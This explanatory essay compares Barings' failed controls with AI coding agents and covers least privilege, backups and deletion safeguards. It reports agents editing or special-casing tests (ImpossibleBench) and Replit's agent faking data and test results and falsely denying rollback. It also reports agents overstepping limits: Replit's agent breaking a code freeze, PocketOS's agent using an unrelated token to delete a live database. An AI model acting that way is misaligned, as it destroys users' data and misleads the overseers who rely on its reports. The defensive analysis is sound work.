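Leeson was responsible for deciding to deceive his employer, but the size of the loss depended much more on how Barings was organized. By the end of September 1992, account 88888 had lost S$8.8 million (about £3 million), and an independent back office would probably have found the loss then. But letting Leeson run both trading and the back office cannot be the whole explanation, since other small brokers combined the two jobs without collapsing. Barings also gave him more than twice its own capital without asking what the money was for.

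### An agent that reports on its own work

A coding agent often changes a program, runs tests to check that it behaves correctly, and then tells the user whether it works. A user who reads only the agent's summary knows as little about the work as Barings' managers in London knew about Nick Leeson's trading in Singapore. The agent may report that every test passed when it never ran them, or when it rewrote a failing test so that it would pass. It may also have filled the database with invented records that make a broken feature appear to work.

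In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) gave coding agents tests that contradicted the written instructions, so an agent could pass only by breaking the instructions. Some agents edited the tests, while others wrote code that recognized a test and returned the expected answer. Hiding the tests almost eliminated the cheating. Making them read-only prevented the edits but not the other ways of cheating.

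The best-known case outside a laboratory involved Replit, a service that lets people build software by describing what they want to an AI agent. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was using Replit to build an application and posting about it on X. He had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent should change nothing without permission. The agent nevertheless ran a command that wiped the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies.

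Lemkin posted screenshots in which the agent admitted that it had broken the freeze and ignored an instruction to ask first. It wrote that it had "panicked" when database queries came back empty. It also told Lemkin that the data couldn't be recovered because Replit couldn't roll back a database, but the rollback worked when Lemkin tried it.

Before the deletion, Lemkin had complained that the agent was using invented data and false reports, including false test results, to hide faults. He also said the agent had created a database of 4,000 fictional people even though he had told it eleven times, in capital letters, not to.

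Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed on X that the agent had deleted data from the production database while working in development, and called this unacceptable. He said Replit had begun automatically separating development databases from production ones. The company was also working on staging environments and a mode that would let users plan with the agent without it changing any code. Masad said the agent had lacked the right internal documentation, and Replit would make it search the documentation in future. Users could already restore a whole project from a backup with one click.

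The evidence for the deletion and the existence of backups therefore comes from both the company and Lemkin. The evidence for the wording of the freeze, the number of records, the invented people and the false test results comes from Lemkin's posts and screenshots. The agent's explanation is weaker evidence than either source's account. A language model asked why it did something produces a plausible answer, which may have little to do with what caused the command. The agent said it "panicked", a word people use about themselves, and an engineer can't work out from that what to repair.

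The false statement about recovery also differs from anything Leeson did, because it made the damage look worse than it was. If Masad was right about the documentation, the agent simply lacked information about the rollback feature. Its report was still useless to Lemkin, who could have abandoned recoverable data if he had believed it. An organization has the same reason to get its information from another source whether an agent is deceptive or merely wrong.

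### Records the agent cannot change

A tool grant should therefore not let an agent write to the logs, tests or balances used to judge it. The table applies this rule to the records that misled Barings and to similar records for agents.

| What people need to know | Source at Barings | Risky source for an agent's work | Better source |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was done | Prices entered by Leeson's staff | The agent's own summary | A log written by the system that ran the command |
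| Whether it worked | Profits reported by Leeson | Tests the agent can edit | A separate program running protected tests |
| What remains | The balance of account 88888 | A spreadsheet the agent maintains, or its statement about backups | The bank's statement, or the backup service |

The rule has to cover every credential the agent can reach, since an administrator's password would let it erase a log. The rule also has to cover the settings that control what gets recorded. Leeson had the software changed to omit account 88888 from the daily reports, so he didn't need to falsify them. An agent that can turn off logging or mark a test to be skipped can keep things out of the record in the same way.

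Someone then has to compare the records. SIMEX had the real prices of Leeson's trades, but they didn't help Barings because nobody in London looked at them. A program can make many of these comparisons automatically. For example, it can reject a claim that all tests passed unless the testing system has recorded a successful run on that exact version of the code.

Separating the two roles causes the most difficulty in testing. Writing tests is one of the most useful things a coding agent does, and some legitimate changes to a program require changes to its old tests. An organization can let the agent add tests freely but have a person review any edit to protected tests. If the agent needs ten such edits a day and each review takes six minutes, reviewing them takes an hour a day, and a busy reviewer may start approving edits without reading them. Hiding the protected tests from the agent prevents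 some cheating, but it also gives the agent less information for fixing honest mistakes.

Protected logs are cheaper than a second employee, but they take up storage and may collect passwords or customers' personal details, so the organization has to restrict who can read them. Small organizations have less of an excuse than Barings, which would have had to pay another person in Singapore. A founder working alone can have the hosting company record commands and run tests under an account the agent cannot use.

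The benefit of separate record-keeping depends on how long the harm takes to build up. Leeson's losses grew for more than two and a half years, so an accurate record at almost any point before 1995 could have saved the bank. The Replit agent wiped the database with one command. A protected log would have shown Lemkin what had happened, and he could have learned from the backup service that the data was recoverable, but neither would have stopped the deletion.

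## Access that covers more than the job

Replit's agent wiped Jason Lemkin's live database while doing development work that gave it no reason to touch production. Many insiders also have access that their role justifies in general, though their current task needs only a small part of it. At Twitter (now X), support staff could act on a president's account as easily as on anyone else's, and the company suffered two very public failures.

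### Twitter's support tools

On November 2, 2017, Donald Trump's Twitter account disappeared for 11 minutes. Twitter first blamed human error, then said a customer support employee had deactivated the account on their last day, according to Fortune's *A Twitter Employee ‘Inadvertently Deactivated’ Trump’s Account on Last Day* (2017).

The employee was Bahtiyar Duysak, a contractor who had been in the job for about four months. A friend said he didn't have much technology experience, according to BuzzFeed News' *This Is The Man Who Deactivated The President’s Twitter Account*. A former senior employee told BuzzFeed News that hundreds of people could deactivate accounts and that it took one click, so Duysak didn't need technology experience to do it. The former employee said Twitter had discussed requiring "two keys" for well-known accounts but never did so.

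Duysak later called the deactivation a mistake. He said he received an alert about Trump's account near the end of his last day and started to deactivate it, according to South China Morning Post's *The ex-Twitter employee who shut Donald Trump's account for 11 minutes*. The account didn't go offline until hours later, and he didn't explain the delay. A Bloomberg article republished by TechCentral describes the deactivation as an act of rebellion. The tools gave him the same power either way, but another person who knew the system told BuzzFeed News that contractors couldn't read private messages or post as the account holder.

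In July 2020, intruders got around those limits by using the support tools to reset passwords and then logging in as the account holders. The New York State Department of Financial Services (DFS), which regulates several of the cryptocurrency companies whose accounts they took over, investigated the attack. According to the summary of its findings in National Law Review's *Cybersecurity Lessons from the Twitter Hack* (2020), a 17-year-old and his accomplices phoned Twitter employees, pretending to be the IT help desk. They offered to fix problems with the VPN that remote staff used to reach the company's network, and sent the employees to a copy of its login page. As the employees typed their passwords, the intruders entered them on the real page, which sent a confirmation request to each employee's phone. Some approved it. Four employees gave up their logins, according to Cooley's *Superintendent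 Linda Lacewell Announces Release of New York State Department of Financial* (2020).

Some of the employees they called had no access to the support tools, but the intruders used those employees' logins to read about Twitter's internal processes, which helped them target colleagues who did have access, according to Twitter's *An update on our security incident* (2020). They went after 130 accounts, posted from 45, opened the private messages of 36 and downloaded the data of seven. Posting as Barack Obama, Elon Musk and others, they promised to double any bitcoin sent to them and collected over $118,000. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase blocked about $1.3 million in additional transfers, according to Chain Bulletin's *New York DFS Reveals Twitter Cybersecurity Issues*. DFS called the intruders "unsophisticated cybercriminals" and warned that a better-resourced group could have used the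 same access to manipulate markets or elections.

DFS found that more than 1,000 Twitter employees had access to the internal tools. *Sources Say More Than 1,000 People at Twitter Had Ability to Aid* (Menn, Paul and Satter, 2020) had earlier reported a similar number, including contractors, from two former employees. Bloomberg put the figure at 1,500, and a Twitter spokeswoman confirmed that 1,500 employees and contractors worked on overseeing accounts. A letter from the Office of Rep. Comer, the senior Republican on the House oversight committee, said that number equaled roughly 40% of Twitter's workforce. The comparison is a little unfair because the 1,500 include contractors, whereas Twitter had told the committee that it had 4,000 employees.

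The number of people with access matters because the intruders had to fool only a few of them. Suppose each person has a 0.1% chance (an invented figure) of falling for such a call in a given year, independently of the others. If *n* people have access, the chance that at least one is fooled is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 63% for 1,000 people and about 10% for 100. But real intruders choose whom to call, and the Twitter group learned from inside the network whom to try next. Shortening the list of people with access therefore probably helps less than this calculation suggests, unless the company also limits what each person can do.

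Twitter's spokeswoman told Bloomberg that employees and contractors had access only to the tools they needed for their jobs, which may well have been true. A support worker can't predict which customers will be locked out, so the job seems to require the power to reset almost any account. But no single request requires the power to reset 130 accounts, and few require access to a president's. Least privilege therefore allows less access when an organization applies it to each task rather than to the whole job.

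After the attack, Twitter sharply cut the number of people with access and warned that it would be slower to answer support requests, review reported posts and process applications from developers. The slowdown suggests that staff had been using much of that access for useful work. In September 2020, Twitter said it had tightened its checks on staff with access, required specific justifications for viewing customer data, and begun requiring security keys that resist fake login pages.

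Requiring people to justify their access prevents misuse only if someone checks the justification. Former employees told Bloomberg that in 2017 and 2018, some contractors filed bogus help requests to look up the personal data of celebrities, including Beyoncé. Some invented complaints about an account and then assigned those complaints to themselves.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS's agent got broad access that no one had decided to give it. On Friday, April 24, 2026, the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in the company's staging environment. By Crane's account, it ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the storage on which Railway keeps a database's files. It found the token it needed in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove custom domains, the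 web addresses of PocketOS's services. The agent used it to send Railway a single request with the command volumeDelete and the identifier of the volume that held the live database. Railway's interface deleted the volume without requiring confirmation.

Afterwards the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether staging and production shared the volume. An agent's explanation of its own behavior is weak evidence, as in the Replit case, but this one at least fits the task it was working on. If the explanation is right, the agent knew how to delete a volume but didn't know what was on this one.

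Crane's latest usable backup was three months old, because Railway stored a volume's backups in the volume itself. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars from companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those companies rebuild their reservations from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers were missing from the restored database, but the payment company Stripe kept billing them.

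OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* lists a 30-hour outage, but this may be a misreading of Crane's account. He wrote that more than 30 hours had passed without Railway telling him whether it could recover the data. By then he had restored the old backup, and his customers were operating again with large gaps in their records.

Much less data was permanently lost than Crane feared in his post. Abdelwahab says PocketOS got all its data back because Railway keeps disaster backups at another site for every customer, including those that haven't set up their own. The agent's command had also deleted the records of PocketOS's ordinary backups, so they looked unavailable in the dashboard.

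Railway then extended the dashboard's 48-hour delay to deletions through the API, according to its *Changelog #0288*. The company also delayed the deletion of the backups.

Railway had already had a warning on April 13, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, when another customer lost a production volume through the same command. *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), a post on Railway's support forum, describes two volumes attached to one database at the same location, which stopped the database from starting. The customer tried to remove the spare volume but deleted the one with the live data. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was permanent.

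A narrower token would probably not have protected that customer, because the task required deleting a volume and both volumes belonged to the same service. The 48-hour delay would have helped both customers, but only PocketOS's agent was using a token made for an unrelated job.

### What each Railway credential would have allowed

Crane and Railway agree that the token had far more power than managing domains requires. Crane says that Railway gave no warning when he created it, and that he would never have stored it if he had known it could delete a production volume. He also complains that Railway's tokens can't be limited by operation, environment or resource, so that every token effectively has an administrator's access. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens did exist, but concedes that the process for creating one "didn't make it obvious which one to pick", and that the easiest path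 produced a token with too much access.

Railway's developer guide, *Public API*, describes four kinds of credential. The fourth, OAuth, lets a user approve particular permissions for another company's software. The table lists the credentials from broadest to narrowest, in Abdelwahab's order, and adds what an agent in PocketOS's position could have done with each.

| Credential | What it covers | What the agent could have done |
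|---|---|---|
| Account token | Everything the user may do, in every workspace | Delete the live volume, or damage any other project in the account |
| Workspace token | Everything in one workspace | Delete the live volume if it was in that workspace, but nothing in other workspaces |
| Project token | One environment of one project | With a staging token, damage staging only. With a production token, probably delete the live volume |
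| OAuth access | Whatever the user approved | Delete the live volume only if the user had approved access that allowed it |

Crane was partly right. His claim that Railway offers no way to limit a token to one environment was too strong, because a project token can be limited that way. But the guide describes no way to limit a project token to certain operations. PocketOS needed to manage domains for its live service, so even the narrowest ordinary token for that job would have had to work in production. If that token also covered volumes there, the agent could still have deleted the database. A token that could only change domains would have prevented the deletion, but of Railway's four credentials, only OAuth seems designed for that kind of limit.

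PocketOS could also have kept the agent from finding the token by storing it somewhere the agent couldn't open, or by giving the agent a separate user account with access only to the staging code. Aaron Rose of Check Point makes a similar proposal in ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe*, arguing that each agent needs its own account, permissions and audit trail. Check Point sells security products, but the argument holds regardless, because an agent that uses a person's login also gets every permission that person has collected over the years.

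Abdelwahab recommends that agents connect through a special Railway server, where the user chooses which workspaces and projects to share and no token stays on the disk. He argues that the server's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue, but a fixed set limits the damage only if it leaves out the dangerous tools or makes the agent wait for approval before using them. The agent must also have no access to a more powerful token, which it could use to bypass the server.

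### How much granted access goes unused

Researchers have measured the gap between granted and needed permissions most carefully in software, because they can compare a program's permissions with its code. In *Permissions on the Loose*, Yeboah-Duako and Datta (2026) examined 789 applications built on AWS Lambda, an Amazon service that runs small programs on demand. They wrote software that reads an application's code, lists every request the application makes to other Amazon services, and works out which permissions those requests need.

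The developers had granted 538,390 permissions, and the applications needed 1,896. More than 99% of the permissions were therefore unnecessary, but the total is misleading because a few careless lines can grant very many permissions. A developer can grant every operation on a service by typing an asterisk, known as a wildcard. One wildcard for Amazon's file storage service covers 106 operations, and ten of the applications had a wildcard covering every operation on every Amazon service.

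The medians, which are a better guide to ordinary practice, were nine permissions granted and one needed. Overall, 47.7% of the applications had more permissions than they needed. Even the applications without wildcards would still have worked with about 62% of their permissions removed.

One application in the study managed a list of tasks. Its five functions shared the same six database permissions, although each needed only one, so the function that displayed the list could also delete tasks. In the study, 88.6% of the applications used a single set of permissions for all their functions. This is convenient for the developer, who writes one list of permissions and never has to work out what each function does.

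These applications came from public projects on the code-sharing site GitHub with at least ten stars (similar to likes). Some may be demonstrations that nobody runs with valuable data, and companies' private systems could be better or worse. Reading code can also miss permissions that a program needs only while running, which would exaggerate the number of excess permissions. Yeboah-Duako and Datta tried to correct for this by adding back permissions that fitted each function's behavior.

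*Granite* (Moazen, Ahmadian and Balliu, 2025) found a similar proportion in GitHub Actions, a service that automatically tests and publishes software when somebody changes the code. Each job it runs is made up of steps, many of which use components written by outsiders, and all the steps in a job share the same permissions. Of 12,915 jobs in popular projects, 46.3% were over-privileged. In one of the paper's examples, a step only has to list the changed files, but it can also approve changes to the project because a later step in the same job needs permission to post comments.

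In March 2025 attackers took over tj-actions/changed-files, the real component in that example, and made it print passwords and keys in the logs of the projects that used it. The attack affected an estimated 23,000 projects. Moazen and colleagues built a system that checks each step's requests separately. In the over-privileged jobs they tested, it removed write access from about 83% of the steps that had it. The system protects only GitHub's own token, so a step could still misuse any other password available to the job.

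Moazen and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which 99.8% of workflows (files that each define one or more jobs) had unnecessary write access. The two studies counted different things, so the lower figure of 46.3% isn't evidence that developers have become more careful.

All these percentages give every permission the same weight, although an unused permission to read a public file matters much less than one to delete a database. Yeboah-Duako and Datta found that 41.3% of the Lambda applications had permissions that could destroy data. Some of those applications must have needed to delete data, so this figure measures possible damage rather than excess permissions.

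### Why the excess accumulates

Broad access is often a default that nobody chose. On GitHub, a workflow that doesn't declare any permissions gets the project's default, which can include permission to change almost everything. *An Empirical Study of Complexity, Heterogeneity, and Compliance of GitHub Actions Workflows* (2025) found that 71.2% of workflows didn't declare any. The most serious common problems it found were omissions of this kind, while developers mostly avoided obviously dangerous settings. Some universities also grant broad access to work computers by default. In a survey of 59 university IT support staff, reported in EdScoop's *Universities still granting admin privileges to all employees, survey finds*, about 30% said their institution automatically gave every employee administrator rights, the same share as five years earlier.

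Changing a default annoys people. The IT staff in the survey increasingly worried that colleagues, particularly faculty, would react badly to restrictions. Administrators also hear about missing permissions much sooner than about excess ones, as Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out. *How do system administrators resolve access-denied issues in the real world?* (2017) describes what administrators do when software refuses a request. The error message often doesn't identify the missing permission, so the administrator tries one change after another until the request works. The last change may have granted far more access than the user needed, but the complaint has gone away, so the administrator has no reason to keep looking.

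Even a careful person can grant too much access when the labels are unclear. To create Railway's most powerful token, a customer selects "No workspace" from a menu, which sounds like the option that grants the least access. Railway's guide also recommends this token for personal scripts and for work on a developer's own computer, where coding agents tend to run.

Amazon offers ready-made lists of permissions for common jobs, so developers don't have to write their own. But Amazon can change these lists later. In December 2021, it accidentally gave its support staff's role permission to read customers' stored files, when it had meant to let them see only descriptions of the files. This mistake broadened the permissions granted in customers' accounts through no fault of the customers.

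Removing access is harder still, because the people who know what somebody needs are often not the people who can change that person's access. Bauer, Cranor and colleagues, in *Real Life Challenges in Access-control Management*, interviewed 13 people who managed access to buildings or computer files at five organizations. The biggest problem for those who operated the systems was knowing what to change and when. Managers had that knowledge, but many couldn't see the current settings. One network administrator said his memory was the most complete record of his organization's permissions. Another, in a department where about ten people made changes, had given up trying to understand the current settings and only checked that each new request didn't break university policy.

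Even when somebody senior takes responsibility for the problem, fixing it has to compete with other work. In 2010 the FTC, the US consumer protection regulator, accused Twitter of failing to restrict administrative controls to employees whose jobs required them. Intruders had taken control of Twitter's systems twice in 2009, and once somebody posted from Barack Obama's account. Twitter settled and agreed to a security program with outside audits every other year for ten years. Former security employees told Bloomberg that the board then heard about excessive insider access almost every year from 2015 to 2019, and that the company put off fixing it for other priorities. Twitter had been without a chief information security officer for seven months when intruders phoned in July 2020 and went on to post from Obama's account again.

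Excess access is more dangerous when an agent has it than when an employee does, because employees leave most of it unused. An employee may have permission to open thousands of folders and never look in them, or forget that an old file contains a token. An agent that gets stuck may search those files within seconds and try any token it finds. Researchers have begun to test how often agents pick a more powerful tool when a weaker one would do.

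An expiry date is a simple way to make excess access visible. If the token for PocketOS's domains had stopped working after a day, it would probably have been useless by the time the agent found it. Anyone who still needed to manage domains would have had to ask for a new token, which would have given the company a reason to reconsider what the token should cover. But a script that runs overnight fails when its token expires, and the engineer who has to get up and fix it may well switch to a token that never expires.

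## Commands without limits and deletions without undo

A narrower token would have saved PocketOS's database, but some jobs need dangerous permissions. Engineers who repair databases must be able to delete their files, and those who maintain a large storage service must be able to shut down servers. When they make a mistake, the damage depends on how much one command can remove and whether anyone can restore it. GitLab, Amazon and Atlassian have published detailed reports on mistakes of this kind.

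### GitLab's deleted database

In January 2017, GitLab.com kept its database on two servers. The primary handled all the load, and the secondary held a constantly updated copy so it could take over if the primary failed. Their names, db1.cluster.gitlab.com and db2.cluster.gitlab.com, differed by one digit.

GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) describes how the trouble began at about 7 p.m. UTC with a sharp rise in database load. Spam probably caused some of the increase, and an automatic job that was deleting a GitLab employee's account and data added to it. After a troll reported the employee for abuse, staff had accidentally scheduled the account for removal.

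By about 11 p.m. the secondary had fallen so far behind that the copying stopped. The primary had already discarded records of changes that the secondary still needed, and GitLab kept no archive of them. The engineers therefore had to empty the secondary's database directory and copy everything again with a program called pg_basebackup.

One of them emptied the directory, but pg_basebackup hung. After a few tries, it reported that the primary had too few connections available for copying. The engineers raised that limit from 3 to 32, but the database then failed to restart because its limit on total connections, which had been 8,000 for almost a year, was far too high. They lowered it to 2,000 and the database restarted, but pg_basebackup still hung without explanation.

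At about 11:30 p.m., an engineer wondered whether the earlier attempts had left files on the secondary and decided to empty its directory again. The engineer ran the deletion on the primary by mistake, noticed within a second or two, and stopped it, but about 300 GB of data was already gone.

The deletion would probably have achieved nothing even on the right server. Another engineer, who wasn't around at the time, later explained that pg_basebackup normally waits silently until the primary starts sending data. Neither GitLab's own instructions nor the program's documentation made this clear.

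### Why nobody knew the backups were failing

GitLab had four ways to recover a database, and the table shows what the engineers found when they needed one.

| Recovery method | Condition on the night |
|---|---|
| Daily export of the database to Amazon's storage service | No files there, because the export had been failing |
| Daily snapshot (a copy of a disk at one moment), used to fill staging | Almost 24 hours old, but an engineer had made another by hand about six hours earlier |
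| Disk snapshots by GitLab's cloud provider, Microsoft Azure | Never turned on for the database servers |
| The secondary server | Already emptied that night |

The export stopped with an error because the export program was version 9.2 and had to match GitLab's database, which ran PostgreSQL 9.6. GitLab's installation package chose the program's version by looking for a database on the same machine. The export ran on a machine that had no database, so the package chose 9.2 by default.

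GitLab's system sent an email whenever a scheduled job failed, but the receiving server rejected these emails because they lacked the authentication it required to prevent forgery. Without error messages, a broken backup looked the same as a working one. Any alarm that sounds only on failure has this weakness. A safer check runs on a separate system and raises an alarm unless it finds a recent backup of a plausible size.

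Nobody at GitLab was responsible for testing the backups. The company had left the Azure snapshots off partly because it assumed its other backup methods were good enough. After the outage, it began monitoring the backups on a public dashboard and taking snapshots every hour. It also planned to test database restores automatically and decided to make one person responsible for keeping data safe.

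GitLab recovered from a snapshot that an engineer happened to have made at 5:20 p.m. to get fresh data for an unrelated test. The snapshot cut the loss from almost 24 hours of data to about six. Copying it back took around 18 hours because GitLab had put staging on cheap, slow disks. GitLab.com was working again by about 6 p.m. on February 1, but it had lost roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts. Customers' code survived because GitLab stored it separately.

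### Amazon's missing servers

Four weeks later, on February 28, an employee at AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, was investigating a slow billing system. The employee's team ran S3, which stores files for many websites and other Amazon services. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia Region*, the employee followed an established procedure to remove a few servers, but entered one input incorrectly and removed many more than intended. Those servers supported the index, which records where every file is, and the system that assigns space to new files. Both systems needed a full restart, and S3 couldn't handle requests in the region until they were running again.

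The employee ran the command at 9:37 a.m. Pacific time, and S3 was back to normal at 1:54 p.m. Amazon had designed S3 to keep working when it lost many servers, but it hadn't fully restarted the affected systems in its larger regions for many years. S3 had grown enormously in that time, and the restart took longer than expected. For the first two hours, Amazon couldn't properly update its service status page because the page's controls depended on S3.

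### Atlassian's deleted customers

In April 2022, Atlassian wanted to remove an old app from customers' sites because it had built the app's functions into Jira, its work-tracking software. According to Atlassian's (2022) incident review, one team asked another to run an existing deletion script but supplied the identifiers of whole customer sites instead of the app's. The interface accepted both kinds of identifier and deleted whatever they referred to without a warning.

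Colleagues had reviewed how the script called the interface but hadn't checked the identifiers. A test in staging couldn't reveal the error because the identifiers didn't exist there. The first run on real customers correctly removed the app from 30 sites because the team had collected those identifiers before the misunderstanding.

The script also had two modes, according to a statement by Atlassian's technology chief, Sri Viswanath, quoted by TechRadar. One marked data for deletion, so that Atlassian could still recover it, and the other deleted data permanently, which the company sometimes had to do for legal compliance. The team used both the wrong mode and the wrong list, as iTnews also reported in *Atlassian blames outage on miscommunication and "faulty script"*.

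Between 7:38 and 8:01 a.m. UTC on April 5, the script deleted 883 sites belonging to 775 customers, one after another. The first complaint arrived at 7:46. If the script ran at a steady pace, it had deleted about 300 sites by then, and stopping it then would have saved nearly 600. But Atlassian's monitoring showed nothing unusual, because the script used a standard deletion process, and staff didn't confirm the connection between the complaint and the script until 8:53.

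Atlassian had backups of the sites but had only restored a few at a time before. Each of its databases held many customers' records, so engineers couldn't roll back a whole database without undoing other customers' work. Their first method created a replacement for each site in about 70 steps and would have taken three weeks to finish. They then developed a method that kept the old identifiers and needed just over 30 steps. The last customers got their sites back on April 18.

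The script had also deleted customers' contact details. Atlassian's support form required a valid site address, so most affected customers couldn't use it to report that their site was gone.

| | GitLab | Amazon S3 | Atlassian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake | Right command, wrong server | Right command, wrong input | Right script, wrong identifiers and mode |
| Length of outage | About 18 hours | 4 hours 17 minutes | Up to 14 days |
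| Data lost | About six hours' worth | None mentioned | At most five minutes' worth |
| Main changes | Clearer server labels, tested backups | Limits on removing servers | Block on bulk site deletion, then soft deletion |

### Agents that deleted the wrong thing

Several people reported similar losses involving AI agents in 2026, though the quality of their evidence varies widely. The engineer Alexey Grigorev, posting as alexeyondata, gave a first-hand account under his own name in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. He described how an agent ran a command that wiped the infrastructure of DataTalks.Club, a platform for online courses.

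Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a second website to Amazon's cloud. He wanted the two sites to share infrastructure to save money and trouble, although Claude advised against it, according to Tom's Hardware. He managed the infrastructure with Terraform, a program that can create or destroy whole collections of servers, networks and databases. Fortune (2026) reported that a setup mistake on a new laptop caused the automation to misidentify which resources were real. The automation was supposed to clean up duplicates, but it destroyed the live system, including the recovery snapshots. Grigorev later got the database back.

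The July case rests on one developer's Reddit post. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that the developer connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database of a personal website and let it run commands on its own. The agent used Prisma, a tool that manages changes to a database's structure. Prisma sometimes needs a disposable "shadow" database, which it empties and rebuilds by replaying saved changes. The agent gave Prisma the live database's address for the shadow database.

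Prisma reset all 22 tables. The site lost its user records, its reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. Two tables disappeared entirely because the saved changes were out of date and didn't include them. The agent then stopped and told the developer that it had destroyed the database and was to blame. Most of the data could be recovered from backups and other sources.

The account of 48,218 files being deleted in 103 seconds also comes from a Reddit post, which is now gone, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* (September 2026). The developer was working on software for analyzing stock options. He had asked Claude Code to make repairs in a copy of the project and leave the original alone, according to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026). The first ten repair tasks went smoothly. The eleventh involved rebuilding the copy, which the developer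 called the mirror.

The mirror contained 614 directory junctions, which look like ordinary Windows folders but lead to another place on the disk, in this case the original files. Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, explains that an existing script couldn't update the mirror, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old copy. That script followed the junctions and deleted original files as well. Its log recorded 55,550 deletions, only 7,332 of them in the mirror.

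The deletions also damaged the project's history in Git, a program that records earlier versions of files. Git could still list thousands of file names but had lost the files' contents, and the developer had no up-to-date copy elsewhere. Antipov notes that nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss. The mechanism is believable, though, because a deletion script that treats junctions as ordinary folders would cause this kind of loss.

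The October case probably didn't involve an agent. The Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet, citing unnamed sources, reported that the production company Mastiff had given an AI agent access to a server, where it erased the finished edit of a season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige*. According to Örn (2026), in *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*, the broadcaster, TV4, confirmed a "technical breakdown" but knew nothing about the AI claim. The story then spread in English through articles such as Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* and Gil (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show*.

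Priestley (2026) reports in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* that TV4 then investigated and found that human error had caused the deletion and no AI was involved. TV4's program director, Mia Lindqvist, said a backup had failed. A named executive and an investigation are better evidence than unnamed sources, so the case doesn't belong on a list of agent failures. The raw footage survived, but the season had to be edited again, and TV4 moved the premiere from November 22 to 2027.

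### Caps and minimums

After its outage, Amazon changed the tool to remove servers more slowly and to refuse any removal that would take a system below the minimum it needs. Both changes limit the damage without requiring the employee to type more carefully.

A cap limits how much a command may remove, either at once or within a certain time. If Atlassian's interface had allowed at most 50 site deletions an hour, evenly spaced, the script would have deleted about 60 sites instead of 883 by 8:53, when staff identified the cause. This assumes they would have found it just as quickly, but with fewer sites disappearing, the first complaint might have come later. The cap would also have slowed legitimate work, since deleting 883 sites on purpose would have taken almost 18 hours.

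A cap should count the customers, records or gigabytes a command affects. A limit of ten items per command would not have stopped GitLab's engineer, who deleted one directory, or PocketOS's agent, which deleted one volume. The cap also has to apply to the total across successive commands. When a request fails for being too large, splitting it up is often sensible, and an agent can do that within seconds without intending to evade a rule.

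A minimum applies to what is left after a command runs. If a system has 100 servers and needs 70, a tool capped at removing ten per command could still leave only 60 after four commands. With a minimum of 70, the tool would refuse the fourth.

For a database, the equivalent rule is never to delete the last complete copy. At 11:30 p.m. the secondary was empty, so a tool enforcing this rule would have blocked the deletion of the data on GitLab's primary. But the engineer was deleting files by hand with an ordinary command, which doesn't check whether another copy exists. Amazon only had to improve its existing tool for removing servers, while GitLab would have had to build a tool for resetting a secondary and persuade its engineers to use it during a late-night emergency.

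### Soft deletion and backups out of reach

Atlassian decided to require soft deletion throughout its systems. By August 2022, it had reduced the number of services that could delete sites and products. That November, it described an upcoming feature that would suspend a site for 14 days before deleting it. Users wouldn't be able to open the site during that time, but its administrators would see a notice and could ask for the site back.

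Making the site inaccessible matters as much as the 14 days. Nobody complained during the Dallas technician's 30-day wait, because the files still opened normally. If the wrong site is suspended, customers notice while Atlassian can still reverse the mistake.

Companies still need a way to delete data permanently, for example when privacy law requires it. Atlassian's script offered both soft and permanent deletion, so choosing the wrong mode was enough to remove the protection. Permanent deletion is safer behind a separate credential that routine scripts and agents don't have. Soft deletion also has to cover every way of deleting the data, as the PocketOS case showed.

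Backups are the last defense, so they have to be stored where whatever damages the original data can't damage them too. An organization can check this by listing everything that an agent's credentials allow it to delete. Any backup on that list may disappear along with the original, as Grigorev's snapshots did. The developer's Git history was in the project folder, where the agent's script could erase it too. Atlassian kept immutable backups, which nobody could alter, for 30 days.

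One way to keep backups separate is to have another system collect them. That system can read the database, but the database server and the agents working on it cannot access the stored copies. Alternatively, a storage service can accept new backups but block their deletion until a set date. Both methods add storage costs and make it harder to remove personal data saved by mistake.

A limit on file access would have been simpler in the September case. If the agent's script had run under a Windows account that could change files only in the mirror, the junctions would still have led it to the original files, but Windows would have blocked the deletion. Claude Code has a built-in sandbox that restricts which files its commands can reach, but Antipov notes that the sandbox doesn't work on Windows without an additional Linux component.

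### Whether to prevent mistakes or recover from them

GitLab chose to focus on recovery and on making it obvious which server an engineer was using, "instead of preventing production engineers from running certain commands". It argued that a safer replacement for the standard delete command would protect only against misuse of that command, not against disk failures or the other ways engineers would find to lose data. GitLab's ideal was an environment where "you can make mistakes but easily and quickly recover from them".

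The agent cases support GitLab's argument against banning commands by name. The Prisma command in July was called "migrate diff", which sounds like a harmless comparison and could easily have been left off a list of forbidden commands. In September the agent wrote its own deletion script. Agents can come up with a new way to delete files whenever a familiar one fails, so banning particular commands works even less well on them than on people.

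Limits on the result are much harder to get around. The July agent could not have erased the live database, through Prisma or anything else, if it had only had permission to read it. Amazon's minimum applies no matter what number the employee types. GitLab's argument doesn't count against controls like these, and a company can adopt them while improving its backups.

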